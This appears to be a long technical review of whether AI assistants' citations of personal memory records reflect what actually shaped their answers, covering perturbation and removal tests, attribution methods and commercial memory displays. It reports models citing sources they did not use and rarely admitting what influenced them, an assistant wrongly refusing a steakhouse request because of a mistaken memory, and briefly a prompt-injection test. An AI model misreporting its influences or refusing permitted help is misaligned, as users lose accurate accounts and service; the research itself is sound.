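Khan and Bhuyan conclude that "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" on the Wikipedia questions. Their three Wikipedia sets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The experiment observes what happens to a citation after an edit, so it doesn't measure the share of unfaithful citations. In the Ledger case, the model may well have used the article about Ledger in the first run. The planted words drew the citation away in the second run, which reveals little about the first.

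The experiment can also count an unfaithful citation as sound. A model that answers from memory and then looks for the best match would choose the article about Ledger, and might still cite it after the edit because it is still the best match. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing passage 4 could count as following the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the passages. After the edit, passage 4 did contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this reading fits. They also always put the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for text in that position could contribute to the rate.

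The experiment shows that the choice of citation depends partly on surface wording. This is a concern for personal memory, where records constantly repeat each other. For example, a reply quotes the clinic's email, the calendar entry copies the email's subject line, and the assistant's own summary repeats both.

### Changing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the other test, which alters the information in the passages. They picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number used the passages, while one that repeats the original number must have learned it in training.

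Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from the model's training rather than the passages. The rate rose with size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from training still carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

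These rates depend on the size of the edit. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model can reasonably reject a nineteenth-century date for a film even if its original answer came from the passage. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, which indicates the source of the answer only if the false value is plausible.

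The researchers also found a serious error in the first version of their experiment. They had changed the numbers in the text of the passages but not in the titles, so a model could read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from the model's training. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use but not their test, because they had removed the original number from every passage. In all 35 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, the model's number was missing from the passages, so a simple search for it would have caught every case.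 The result shows that these checkers miss a changed date. Unedited passages would contain the number, so even a perfect support check would detect no problem.

The most successful of ten automatic signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. At best, 45% of the answers it flagged came from the model's training, so it was too unreliable for flagging citations to users.

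### Looking inside the model

Both previous experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching, which swaps parts of the model's internal state between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model usually cited the document when it was relevant and left out the citation when it was not.

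A model of this type processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each word. Both produce lists of numbers called activations. The researchers copied the activations of one part from one run into the other and measured how strongly the model then preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. If D is the difference between the model's scores for those two characters, the effect of a patch is

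(D after the patch − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document).

Suppose D is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one attention head into the irrelevant run raises D to −1. The effect is (−1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2, so that head alone restores a fifth of the preference for citing.

No single part of the model controlled the decision. Restoring one attention head typically recovered 10–30% of the preference, while disrupting one particular head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. Citing seems to require many parts to work together, which makes it easier to disrupt than to induce.

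Early in the process, the model matches names, linking "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The state at the second "Uganda" then carries a signal that later layers use. Replacing the state at that one word could restore or break the citation, even though the text of the question was the same in both runs.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened the parts they had identified. Multiplying the output of the parts that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of the necessary parts by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 harder questions that each required several documents, strengthening the parts raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

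These changes affect when the model cites without making it rely more on the documents. If anything, they are a reason for caution, because the same answer can gain or lose its citation when someone strengthens or weakens a few of the model's internal components.

Van Dort and Heuss argue that the citation may come from a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Their evidence is suggestive, but they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't determine how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, with one document at a time, and patched only examples with the same sentence structure.

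If assistants do rely on matching names, they would have trouble citing personal records correctly. The email, the calendar entry and the parking correction all mention the clinic, so an assistant could not use the name to tell which one supplied the appointment time.

### Larger and newer models

Activation patching requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. To plant words or change facts, researchers only need to edit the input, so they could run these tests on any model. In the closest large test so far, researchers ask models to report what influenced them.

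In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven commercial models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The user suggested an answer, and the model had to end its response with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in four runs without the suggestion.

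| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Most of the models almost always reported "none", whether or not the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion nearly as often when it had made no difference as when it had changed the answer. Larger size and newer training have evidently not solved the problem, although the strongest models adopted few of the suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 cases in which the suggestion changed its answer.

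Models treat a user's suggestion differently from a stored record. Zhou and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, never named an influential suggestion but named an influential search result 94% of the time. When a search result had made no difference, the model still named it 49% of the time. An assistant may therefore cite records more often than these figures for suggestions imply, without being any better at identifying which ones influenced its answer.

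Other recent scores with "faithfulness" in their name don't necessarily test whether a model used the text it cites. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a citation faithfulness of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 and 0.758 for a system designed to correct citations. Its measure assesses only whether the supplied text supports the answer, and GPT-5.5's low score could reflect true statements that the cited text doesn't contain.

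### Training a model to cite what it used

Many methods for training models to cite sources reward citations that support the answer or are well formed. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), a model gains 5 points for a correct citation, loses 5 for a wrong one and loses 10 for citing a passage that doesn't exist. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives search agents extra reward for well-cited reasoning, but only if the final answer is right. Neither reward would distinguish citing the email a model used from citing a calendar entry that gives the same time.

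Teaching a model to produce valid citations is also much easier than teaching it to base its answers on the cited evidence. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to cite cells in a table. After training on examples, about 99% of their citations were valid, but they scored only about 22% for faithfulness to the cited cells. The researchers added reinforcement learning to improve faithfulness.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, base the reward on influence. For each statement, it is

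log P(statement | only the cited sentences) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences).

The reward is high if the model is likely to produce the statement from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to produce it without them. Suppose the model gives "The appointment is at 15:00" a probability of 0.8 if it has the email, the calendar entry or both, and 0.05 if it has neither. Citing only the email gives a reward of log(0.8/0.8) = 0, because the model still has the calendar entry when the email is removed. Citing both gives log(0.8/0.05), or about 2.8. The reward therefore favors citing both, as a user checking the time would want.

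SelfCite writes the statement first, generates up to ten possible citations for it and keeps the one with the highest reward. A citation added afterwards can therefore still reflect what influenced the statement, if the system selects it for its effect on the statement rather than its resemblance to it. The researchers also trained the model to prefer the selected citations. They had to limit the length of citations because the model could otherwise raise its reward by citing more sentences.

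The two methods together raised a combined score for citation precision and recall from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. A separate model calculated that score by judging whether the cited sentences support the statements. The improvement therefore shows that rewarding influence leads to citations that better support the statements, but not how much more often the model cites what it used.

Zhou and colleagues directly tested the effect on reported influence. Their method, CREDIT, compares a model's answers with and without a piece of information, then corrects the model's final "relied on" line to match the result of that comparison. The model trains on its own responses with only that line changed, so nobody has to label the data.

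They averaged accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing scores 0.50. For user suggestions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A model could also score well by naming the suggestion whenever its answer matched it, so they separately scored the answers that agreed with the suggestion. On those, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.77, which means the model had learned something about whether its answers depended on the suggestion. For passages from another benchmark that argued for a wrong answer, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

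After the model was trained to mention the influence in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 for doing so, but the score for its final line stayed at 0.50. A user who reads only the answer would therefore have gained nothing from the training.

The method worked less well in some cases that matter for memory. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for search results from 0.72 to 0.53. When two pieces of information supported conflicting answers, the fully trained model scored only 0.75. Full training barely raised the score for notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the conversation (0.62 to 0.63). This training therefore can't be relied on to make an assistant cite memories stored in its system prompt.

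CREDIT would also get the clinic example wrong, because it removes one piece of information at a time. The answer stays 15:00 if only the email or only the calendar entry is removed, so the corrected line would be "none", although the model needed at least one of them to know the time. Removing records that agree as a group, as SelfCite does when it cites both, would avoid this.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting experiment during training and penalizing the model if its citation moves to the text where the words were planted, but they have not tried this. It might work well on Wikipedia questions. In a personal memory, however, a second record with the same words is often real evidence, and a model trained this way might learn to ignore it.

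### From encyclopedia passages to personal records

None of these experiments used personal records. Most used questions about public facts. A model can answer many of these questions from training and then find a matching citation, but this risk should be much lower for facts like the time of a user's clinic appointment, which the model could not have learned in training.

Abbas and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They first asked Qwen2.5-7B each question without any passages to see which numbers it could produce on its own. It later ignored the edited passages in 13.2% of cases (29 of 220) when it could produce the number, but in only 2.9% (6 of 205) when it couldn't. A personal appointment is like the numbers it couldn't produce. The comparison covers only one small model and few cases, but the difference is large and in the expected direction.

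Other parts of a personal answer are easier to guess. A model might allow 10 minutes for parking because that is a common allowance, and cite the user's correction only because it agrees. A recommendation can also match a stored record by chance. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that stores a user's peanut allergy and later suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. If it had suggested a dish without peanuts and cited the allergy, the user could not have known whether the record affected the suggestion, since many dishes contain no peanuts. The researchers therefore test separately whether an agent can recall a preference and whether it acts on it.

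Benchmark designers can limit how often a model succeeds by guessing. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) includes tasks that can't be solved without a stored fact, so a model without memory has to guess among three options and is right only about a third of the time. A score well above that shows that the model used its memory, but not that it would cite the right record.

Confusion between records is the greater danger in a personal memory, and these experiments are less reassuring about it. The tests with planted words show that a model's citation can move to another passage with the same wording, and this effect doesn't depend on the answer being public knowledge. It could be even more common in a personal memory because personal records overlap so much, but tests on Wikipedia passages can't show how common.

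An engineer could test whether the assistant used the record it cites by giving each record a different value. In a copy of the user's memory, the engineer could change the appointment time to 15:20 in the email and 15:40 in the calendar, then ask the assistant when the appointment is. If it answered 15:40 but cited the email, that would show that the time came from the calendar instead. The engineer would have to change every copy of the time, including those in the email's subject line and the assistant's own summary, to avoid repeating the mistake that Abbas and colleagues made with titles.

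This test also has a weakness, because the edited records contradict each other. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B detected the false value in about a quarter of cases, reported both numbers and objected to the source. A good assistant would probably ask the user which time is right, so the engineer would not learn where it gets the time when the records agree.

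## Measuring a record's influence by removing it

An engineer can measure a record's influence by removing it, running the assistant again and comparing the two answers. Removing the record instead of editing it avoids creating contradictions. If explicit rules compute the answer, the second run is unnecessary.

### Answers computed by rules

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced how-provenance. They call its formulas provenance polynomials, and the one for the 14:14 departure is

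(E1 + C1) × T1 × T2 × T3 × T4 × K1.

Each record is a variable. E1 is the clinic's email, C1 is the calendar entry, T1 to T4 are the past trips, and K1 is the parking correction.

Setting a record's variable to 0 and the others to 1 shows what happens without that record. With every record present, the formula gives 2, the number of ways to reach the answer. Without the email, it gives (0 + 1) × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the answer still has support. This drop from 2 to 1 could prompt a warning that the appointment time now depends on a single record. Removing the calendar entry as well gives 0, which means nothing supports the answer.

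A flat list of records can't show whether a result would remain if one of them were removed. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results come from records r and s, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 removes the first result but leaves the second as 2s².

Marking a record's variable as false can avoid a lot of recomputation when many steps follow from that record. *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (2020) contrasts this method with deleting the record and repeating the whole sequence of database updates.

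Setting T4 to 0 in the clinic formula makes the whole expression 0, which correctly indicates that 14:14 no longer follows. But the other three trips still give a departure time of 14:16, and to find that time, the software has to keep the calculation as well as the formula.

The correction causes a subtler problem because the assistant uses the old 5 minutes only if no correction exists. Setting K1 to 0 gives 0, as if there were no answer, when the right answer is 14:19. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) describes a similar failure with a statement about a network. The statement is still true after two links are deleted, but setting their variables to 0 makes it look false. The paper's solution is to give the absence of a fact its own variable. The formula for 14:19 would then contain the old parking record and the absence of K1.

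### Two runs instead of a formula

A language model leaves no formula, so someone has to run it again. The usual test, called leave-one-out, defines a record's influence as

result with all the records − result without that record.

The result can be a value in the answer, such as the departure time. It can also be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, as in the version given by *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026):

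log P(answer | all records) − log P(answer | all records except one).

In this version the model scores the old answer again instead of writing a new one, so chance differences in wording don't affect the result. But outsiders often can't run it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that hosted models typically don't provide the probabilities the method needs.

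For the clinic answer, suppose the assistant averages the remaining trips, rounds to whole minutes, and goes back to the old parking allowance if K1 is missing.

| Removed | New departure time | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| K1 (correction) | 14:19 | 5 minutes later |
| E1 (email) | 14:14 | none |
| C1 (calendar) | 14:14 | none |
| E1 and C1 | no answer | |
| T1 (31 minutes) | 14:12 | 2 minutes earlier |
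| T2 (34 minutes) | 14:13 | 1 minute earlier |
| T3 (36 minutes) | 14:14 | none |
| T4 (43 minutes) | 14:16 | 2 minutes later |

A record can go into a calculation without changing the result. The assistant included T3 in the average, but removing it would leave the average the same because T3 happens to equal it. A complete citation has to include T3, but should not give it a label such as "changed this answer".

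### When two records say the same thing

The email and the calendar entry are a more serious problem. A display based on leave-one-out would wrongly suggest that neither mattered, and so would CREDIT.

Some methods would then misidentify where the fact came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adapts leave-one-out to separate facts in the input from facts the model learned in training. It converts the drops in probability into shares and attributes a source's content to training if that source's share is below average. If no single removal lowers the probability, it attributes everything to training. It would then wrongly conclude that the model learned the time of a private clinic appointment from its training text.

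Abbas and colleagues measured how well removing passages distinguishes answers that came from those passages from answers that came from training. Their score is the chance that the test ranks a random answer of the first kind above one of the second, so guessing scores 0.5. Across six models, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and removing all the passages at once scored between 0.62 and 0.75. They suggest that after a removal the model often gets the same value from another passage or from its training. Personal facts should rarely be in the training data, so removing every copy of an appointment time ought to work better than removal did in their tests, but removing only one copy would still fail because the model could use another.

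Benchmarks can hide this weakness by dropping many of the questions about repeated facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined one such benchmark. Its builders covered parts of a page, kept the part whose loss hurt the answer most, and discarded ambiguous cases. Of 145 source questions, 30 concerned a fact that appeared more than once. The benchmark retained only 11 of those 30 (37%), compared with 78 of the other 115 (68%). A method could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a personal memory, where copies are common.

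Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If an answer requires two records, removing either one eliminates the answer, so each appears responsible for all of it.

### Splitting the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain. A record's Shapley value is how much the result improves when that record is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the records one at a time. These values always add up to the total improvement from adding all the records.

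Suppose an email and a calendar entry both give the appointment time, and knowing it is worth 1. Whichever record comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/2 across the two orders. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which studies duplicate attempts at a reasoning problem, proves that identical items in larger groups also share the group's value equally, whereas leave-one-out can underestimate that value.

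The shares are harder to interpret for a whole answer. Give a set of clinic records the value 1 if it satisfies the polynomial above and 0 if it doesn't. The email gets credit only when it is added after the trips and the correction but before the calendar entry. The chance of that order is 1/7 × 1/6 = 1/42, so the email's share is 2.4%. The calendar entry also gets 2.4%, while the correction and each of the trips get 4/21, or 19%. A user who saw those percentages would think the appointment time hardly mattered, but no departure time can be worked out without it.

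Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every combination of records. Seven records have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so the assistant would need 127 runs beyond the original, compared with seven for leave-one-out. Twenty records have more than a million combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) considers the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. Sampling some of the orders in which records can be added takes less computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) recommends leave-one-out when computation is scarce and Shapley values when accuracy matters more.

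*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids the repeated runs in another way. It scores each source once on how well it supports each key point of an answer, then calculates exact Shapley values from those scores. This suits its purpose of crediting the publishers whose pages a search engine uses. But the method doesn't remove anything from the model's input, so it measures support rather than influence. It would give the email and the calendar entry the same credit whichever one the model had used.

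Even a full set of reruns can't show which of the two records the model used. If it used the calendar and would have turned to the email only if the calendar were missing, each record would still have a Shapley value of 1/2, because the equal split comes from a rule for sharing credit. Finding out which record the model used takes a different test, such as giving each record a different time and checking which time appears in the answer.

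### ContextCite and random removals

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to score many sources with few runs. It calls the scores contributive because they measure what led the model to a statement, while corroborative scores measure what supports it. The method removes a random selection of sentences, measures how likely the model still is to produce the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple equation in which each sentence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which is its score. The fit favors equations in which most scores are zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

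In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would take 98 runs. Across three datasets and two small models of the time, 32 runs did at least as well as leave-one-out and three other methods at finding influential sentences.

Random removals help with duplicates because both copies are sometimes missing at once. In the SelfCite example, the probability of the appointment statement was 0.8 with either record or both, and 0.05 with neither. ContextCite uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are 1.39 for 0.8 and −2.94 for 0.05. With enough runs and no penalty on the scores, each record gets a score of 2.17, half their difference, whereas leave-one-out gives each record 0.

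However, the equation is wrong about removing a single record. It predicts that losing the email would lower the probability from 0.92 to 0.58, but the actual probability would stay at 0.8. An equation that only adds can't represent a case where either record is enough. A high ContextCite score therefore doesn't prove that the answer would change without that record.

The benefit also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being removed, all five copies of a fact will be missing in only one run out of 32 on average. This may help explain why ContextCite scored 0.507, no better than guessing, when Abbas and colleagues tested it on one model.

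ContextCite is better at finding a single source with a strong effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a text and the attack succeeded, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They also found that a model judged its own answers more accurately when it received only the most influential sentences. With either kind of score, an assistant could check whether the most influential record supports the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have misread the record.

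Engineers can reduce the computation further by running the removal tests on a smaller model than the one that answered. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that the scores match the original model's less closely as the substitute gets smaller.

### Paired answers and grades of influence

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to stored memories, usually to improve the memory rather than to inform the user.

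*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to decide what an assistant should store. In its example, a user looks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant wrongly notes that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, the assistant refuses to help with the user's birthday dinner at a steakhouse.

Before storing a record, ConMem generates three possible future questions. The record should help with the first, make no difference to the second, and seem relevant to the third without applying to it. For the parking correction, these might concern a trip to the clinic, a recipe and a trip to the airport. A model answers each question with and without the record. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which one had the record. An auditor who does know decides whether the record changed the answer. ConMem adds points for helpful changes, subtracts them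 for unnecessary or risky ones, and stores the record if the total is positive. If the total is zero, another judge decides.

On 1,079 records, ConMem matched users' own decisions about what to store 75.2% of the time. That is only slightly better than storing everything, which would have matched 72.2% of the time, and ConMem rejected only 39.3% of the records that users did not want stored. With GPT-5.6-sol in place of Qwen3.8-Max, the match rate rose to 77.9%.

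A more useful result came from removing the auditor, which cut agreement to 55.1%. One answer can be better than another for reasons unrelated to the record, so comparing only their quality attributes chance differences to the record. This problem affects any test that has a model write a second answer.

The full procedure takes 14 model calls per record and doesn't explain any particular answer. But an assistant could use the same comparison after answering. The question and one of the two answers would already exist, so testing a record would take one new answer and two judgments.

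Removing a record can also change anything from a single word to the choice of treatment. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three grades of influence for every fact in a memory. A fact graded Ignore has no effect on the answer, one graded Bound gives limited local support, and one graded Control determines an important conclusion. For the clinic question, a peanut allergy should be graded Ignore, a liking for short answers Bound, and the parking correction Control.

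Models are poor at giving each fact the right amount of influence. GPT-5.6-sol had the best overall score, but it did this for every fact in only 28.4% of its responses. It overused at least one fact in 53.3% of responses and underused at least one in 35.8%.

Another model assigned these grades by comparing each response with a written guide for each fact. A human agreed with 96.7% of 150 sampled grades, and most disagreements were between Bound and Control. Both the human and the model judged only what is visible in the text. If an assistant guessed the 10 minutes for parking, the grading model would probably grade the response as Control by the correction, although the answer would have been the same without the correction.

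Cao and colleagues use removal when they train models. They take a group of facts out of the input, keep the response fixed and compare the probability of each word before and after. In the clinic answer, removing K1 should lower the probability of "10 minutes" and "14:14" but hardly lower that of "15:00". An interface could highlight the affected words, which would be more informative than marking the whole answer.

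### A cheap substitute: counting shared words

Reruns take time, so *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out with a much simpler score, the share of a record's distinct words that also appear in the answer. The comparison used 1,905 questions about long conversations, with five retrieved records for each.

| Score | Correlation with retrieval success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
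| Shared words | 0.447 | 6.7 ms |
| Leave-one-out | 0.493 | 67 ms |

Leave-one-out was better than counting words by 0.046 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.081) and took ten times as long. This is only limited support for counting words, because the comparison doesn't show how well either method scores a single record. Anand and colleagues averaged the scores of the five records and checked whether the average was higher when the search had found the right evidence. A method could assign all five scores to the wrong records and get the same correlation, because the average would not change.

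The clinic example shows that counting shared words can badly underrate a record's influence. The correction, "Allow ten minutes to park at the clinic", has eight words. If the assistant answers "Leave at 14:14", the two share only the word "at", so the correction scores 1/8 even though it moved the departure by five minutes. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss paraphrases, numbers and short evidence, which are common in personal records.

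Their system uses the scores for individual records only to adjust later searches, so the scores don't need to be accurate. It ranks records higher in those searches if they appear to have helped before. This alone improved the share of needed evidence in the top five by 0.42 percentage points, which could be chance. The gain reached 1.50 points when the system also tried out rarely retrieved records and gave credit only for confident answers.

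### What a retrieval log cannot determine

Behnam's theorem shows that an assistant that always retrieves the same number of records cannot skip the tests and learn each record's value from its history of retrievals and successes, although doing so would take even less computation. A small example shows why.

Suppose a memory has three records, A, B and C, and the assistant always retrieves two. After thousands of questions, it has succeeded 90% of the time with A and B, 70% with A and C, and 60% with B and C. The simplest model predicts the success rate by adding the value of each retrieved record to a baseline, the success rate with no records. All three rows of this table fit these success rates exactly.

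| Baseline | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | −10 |

Record C helps in the first row, has no effect in the second and does harm in the third. Lowering the baseline by 40 points and raising each record's value by 20 leaves every prediction the same, because two records are always present. More questions can't help, since each one also retrieves two records. We can tell from the history that A is worth 10 points more than B and B 20 points more than C, but not whether the assistant would do better without C.

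Retrieving A alone would show which row is correct. If the assistant then succeeded 70% of the time, only the second row would fit. The theorem also covers records that help only in combination, but the assistant then needs more than two retrieval sizes to determine everything.

If every search that finds the clinic's email also finds the calendar entry, the history can show at most their combined value. Behnam treats records that always appear together as one record.

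Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of a single record. Varying the number of retrieved records barely helped, because a ranked search returns nested sets, with the top three always part of the top five. Behnam's remedy fills some of the search's result slots with relevant records that the search has seldom returned. On one set of questions, this raised the share of records with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On long conversations, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

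The 79.7% figure came from asking 300 questions 24 times each. Someone who asks about the clinic twice a year won't generate that many answers to compare, and would be unlikely to want the assistant to experiment with the answers they get.

*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) studies records that a search never returns. Removing such a record from the store changes nothing, so it looks worthless even if it contains what the user needs. The search never returned 54% of the needed records in one benchmark and 67% in another. When Behnam and Wang removed records from the store at random, the model still received the same records in 52% of cases.

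Their solution reserves a few places in the model's input for records drawn at random. The chance that a needed record scored higher than an unneeded one rose from 0.54 to 0.66. Scores for one particular question did better, at 0.78 compared with 0.58 for scores averaged over questions. No average over past questions correlated above 0.10 with a record's usefulness for new ones. These low correlations fit the results in *MEMOIR*, where a weak signal improved the search slightly. They are also a strong argument against permanently marking a record as "important", because a correction about parking that decides one answer is irrelevant to nearly all others.

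The work also shows that "without this record" can mean two things. An engineer can remove a record from the model's input and leave its place empty, which tests the record's effect on this answer. Deleting the record from the store is a different test, because the next search puts another record in its place. A user who is about to delete a record needs the result of this second test.

### Which measure could support "changed this answer"

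Of these measures, directly comparing the answers with and without the record best fits the label "changed this answer", because the label is a claim about what the answer would otherwise have been. Shapley and ContextCite scores both give the email credit even though removing it alone changes nothing. A judge who reads only the response can't distinguish influence from coincidence, and a retrieval log doesn't concern any single answer. The theorem about logs doesn't rule out this comparison, since an assistant that still has the question and the retrieved records can run them again.

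If a model writes the answer freely, the assistant should repeat the original run a few times before removing any records. If the departure time already varies between 14:14 and 14:15, a one-minute shift after a removal doesn't show that the removed record influenced the answer.

The assistant also has to look for duplicates. In the clinic example, removing E1, C1 or T3 alone has no effect. One more run without all three gives no answer, which reveals that some of them back each other up, and testing the three pairs identifies the email and the calendar entry. That makes 11 runs in addition to the original and any repeats, far fewer than 127. The result could look like this:

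> K1 changed this answer. With the earlier parking allowance, it would be 14:19.
> E1 and C1 both give the appointment time, so either one is enough.
> T3 was part of the average but didn't change the result.

Eleven runs are still too many for every answer, so the assistant could test a record only when the user asks about it. Testing takes more work for agents that act through tools, because each removal means repeating all the later steps. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the influence of harmful records in advance and trains a second model to predict it in a single pass. Such a prediction could justify telling the user that a record "may have changed this answer", and the assistant could run the actual comparison on request.

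## What deployed assistants show their users

The displays in today's commercial assistants are simpler than a label such as "changed this answer". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat each show in some way which chats, memories or files went into an answer. The companies' help pages and announcements are the best guide to what users can see and do, but they can't establish how often the displays are right.

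### ChatGPT's path from saved memories to sources

ChatGPT's first memory feature was a list of short notes that users could read and delete in the settings. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the notes weren't linked to specific conversations, so users couldn't trace a wrong note back to the chat it came from. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats directly, and users could ask it what it had learned from those chats.

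On January 15, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a better search for details from past chats on the paid Plus and Pro plans. Any past chat that ChatGPT used to answer a question about those details now appeared as a source the user could open. On May 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced "memory sources" for all consumer plans. These also cover answers that ChatGPT personalizes without being asked, such as recommending a tea shop because the user often goes to a similar one.

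In ChatGPT, a Sources button under the answer opens a list of sources. The list can include five kinds of item, according to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT leaves the list out when the user shares the chat.

| Source | What the user may be able to do |
|---|---|
| Past chat | open or delete it |
| Saved memory | review, correct or delete it |
| Custom instruction, which the user wrote for all chats | review it |
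| File | open it |
| Email from a connected account | open it |

Users may also be able to mark a source as relevant or not relevant. The help article doesn't explain whether this affects only answers to similar questions or all later answers.

In the clinic example, the user could correct the parking allowance from this list only if ChatGPT had stored it as a saved memory. If the wrong value were in an old chat, the user could use the list to delete the whole chat or mark it as not relevant, but not to edit the value. The user could still state the right value in a new message, but would then have two chats with different values.

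### Hiding, correcting and deleting

In June 2026, OpenAI added a memory summary, an overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalize its answers. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. For some passages they can also select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information without deleting the source.

OpenAI presents that option as an alternative to telling ChatGPT not to use the information but, as the option's name suggests, promises only that ChatGPT will refer to it less often. If an assistant kept using a fact but stopped mentioning it, its answers would be harder to check.

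Deleting something completely can take several steps, because ChatGPT may hold the same information in the summary, a saved memory, a chat, a file and a connected app. The user has to delete a saved memory and the chat it came from separately. Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A list of sources could help a user find all the copies, but only if the list is complete.

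Google's Gemini has the same problem with apps such as Gmail. Google tells users to both delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find it in a remaining chat or the app.

Anthropic's Claude now stores its memory as a set of topics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these topics remain when the user deletes the conversation they came from. An older version removed deleted conversations from its memory summary. The newer design protects useful memories from accidental deletion, but it can also keep a conclusion after the evidence is gone, so that nobody can check it against what the user said.

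### What a source list can leave out

OpenAI warns that memory sources may not show every factor that shaped an answer. For example, it says the list may contain some of the most relevant past chats instead of all those ChatGPT "searched and referenced". The citations are incomplete if the list omits a chat that ChatGPT relied on, though omitting one it searched and ignored does no harm.

This warning seems to conflict with the January promise that any past chat used to answer a question would appear. Both could be true, because the promise covered questions about past chats and the warning covers personalized answers in general. A user looking at a list has no obvious way to tell which applies.

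Some influences on an answer may not have an item to list. The memory summary can leave out details from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. ChatGPT may also use a memory when it writes a web search. For example, it might add "vegetarian" to a restaurant search because of an old chat. The answer could cite each restaurant's website correctly, but a complete list of sources would also include the old chat, because it affected which restaurants appeared in the results.

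When ChatGPT shows no sources for an answer, the user also can't tell whether it used no memories or used one that the list missed. It may have used none, because ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every question, and its "fast answers" to common factual questions never use memory.

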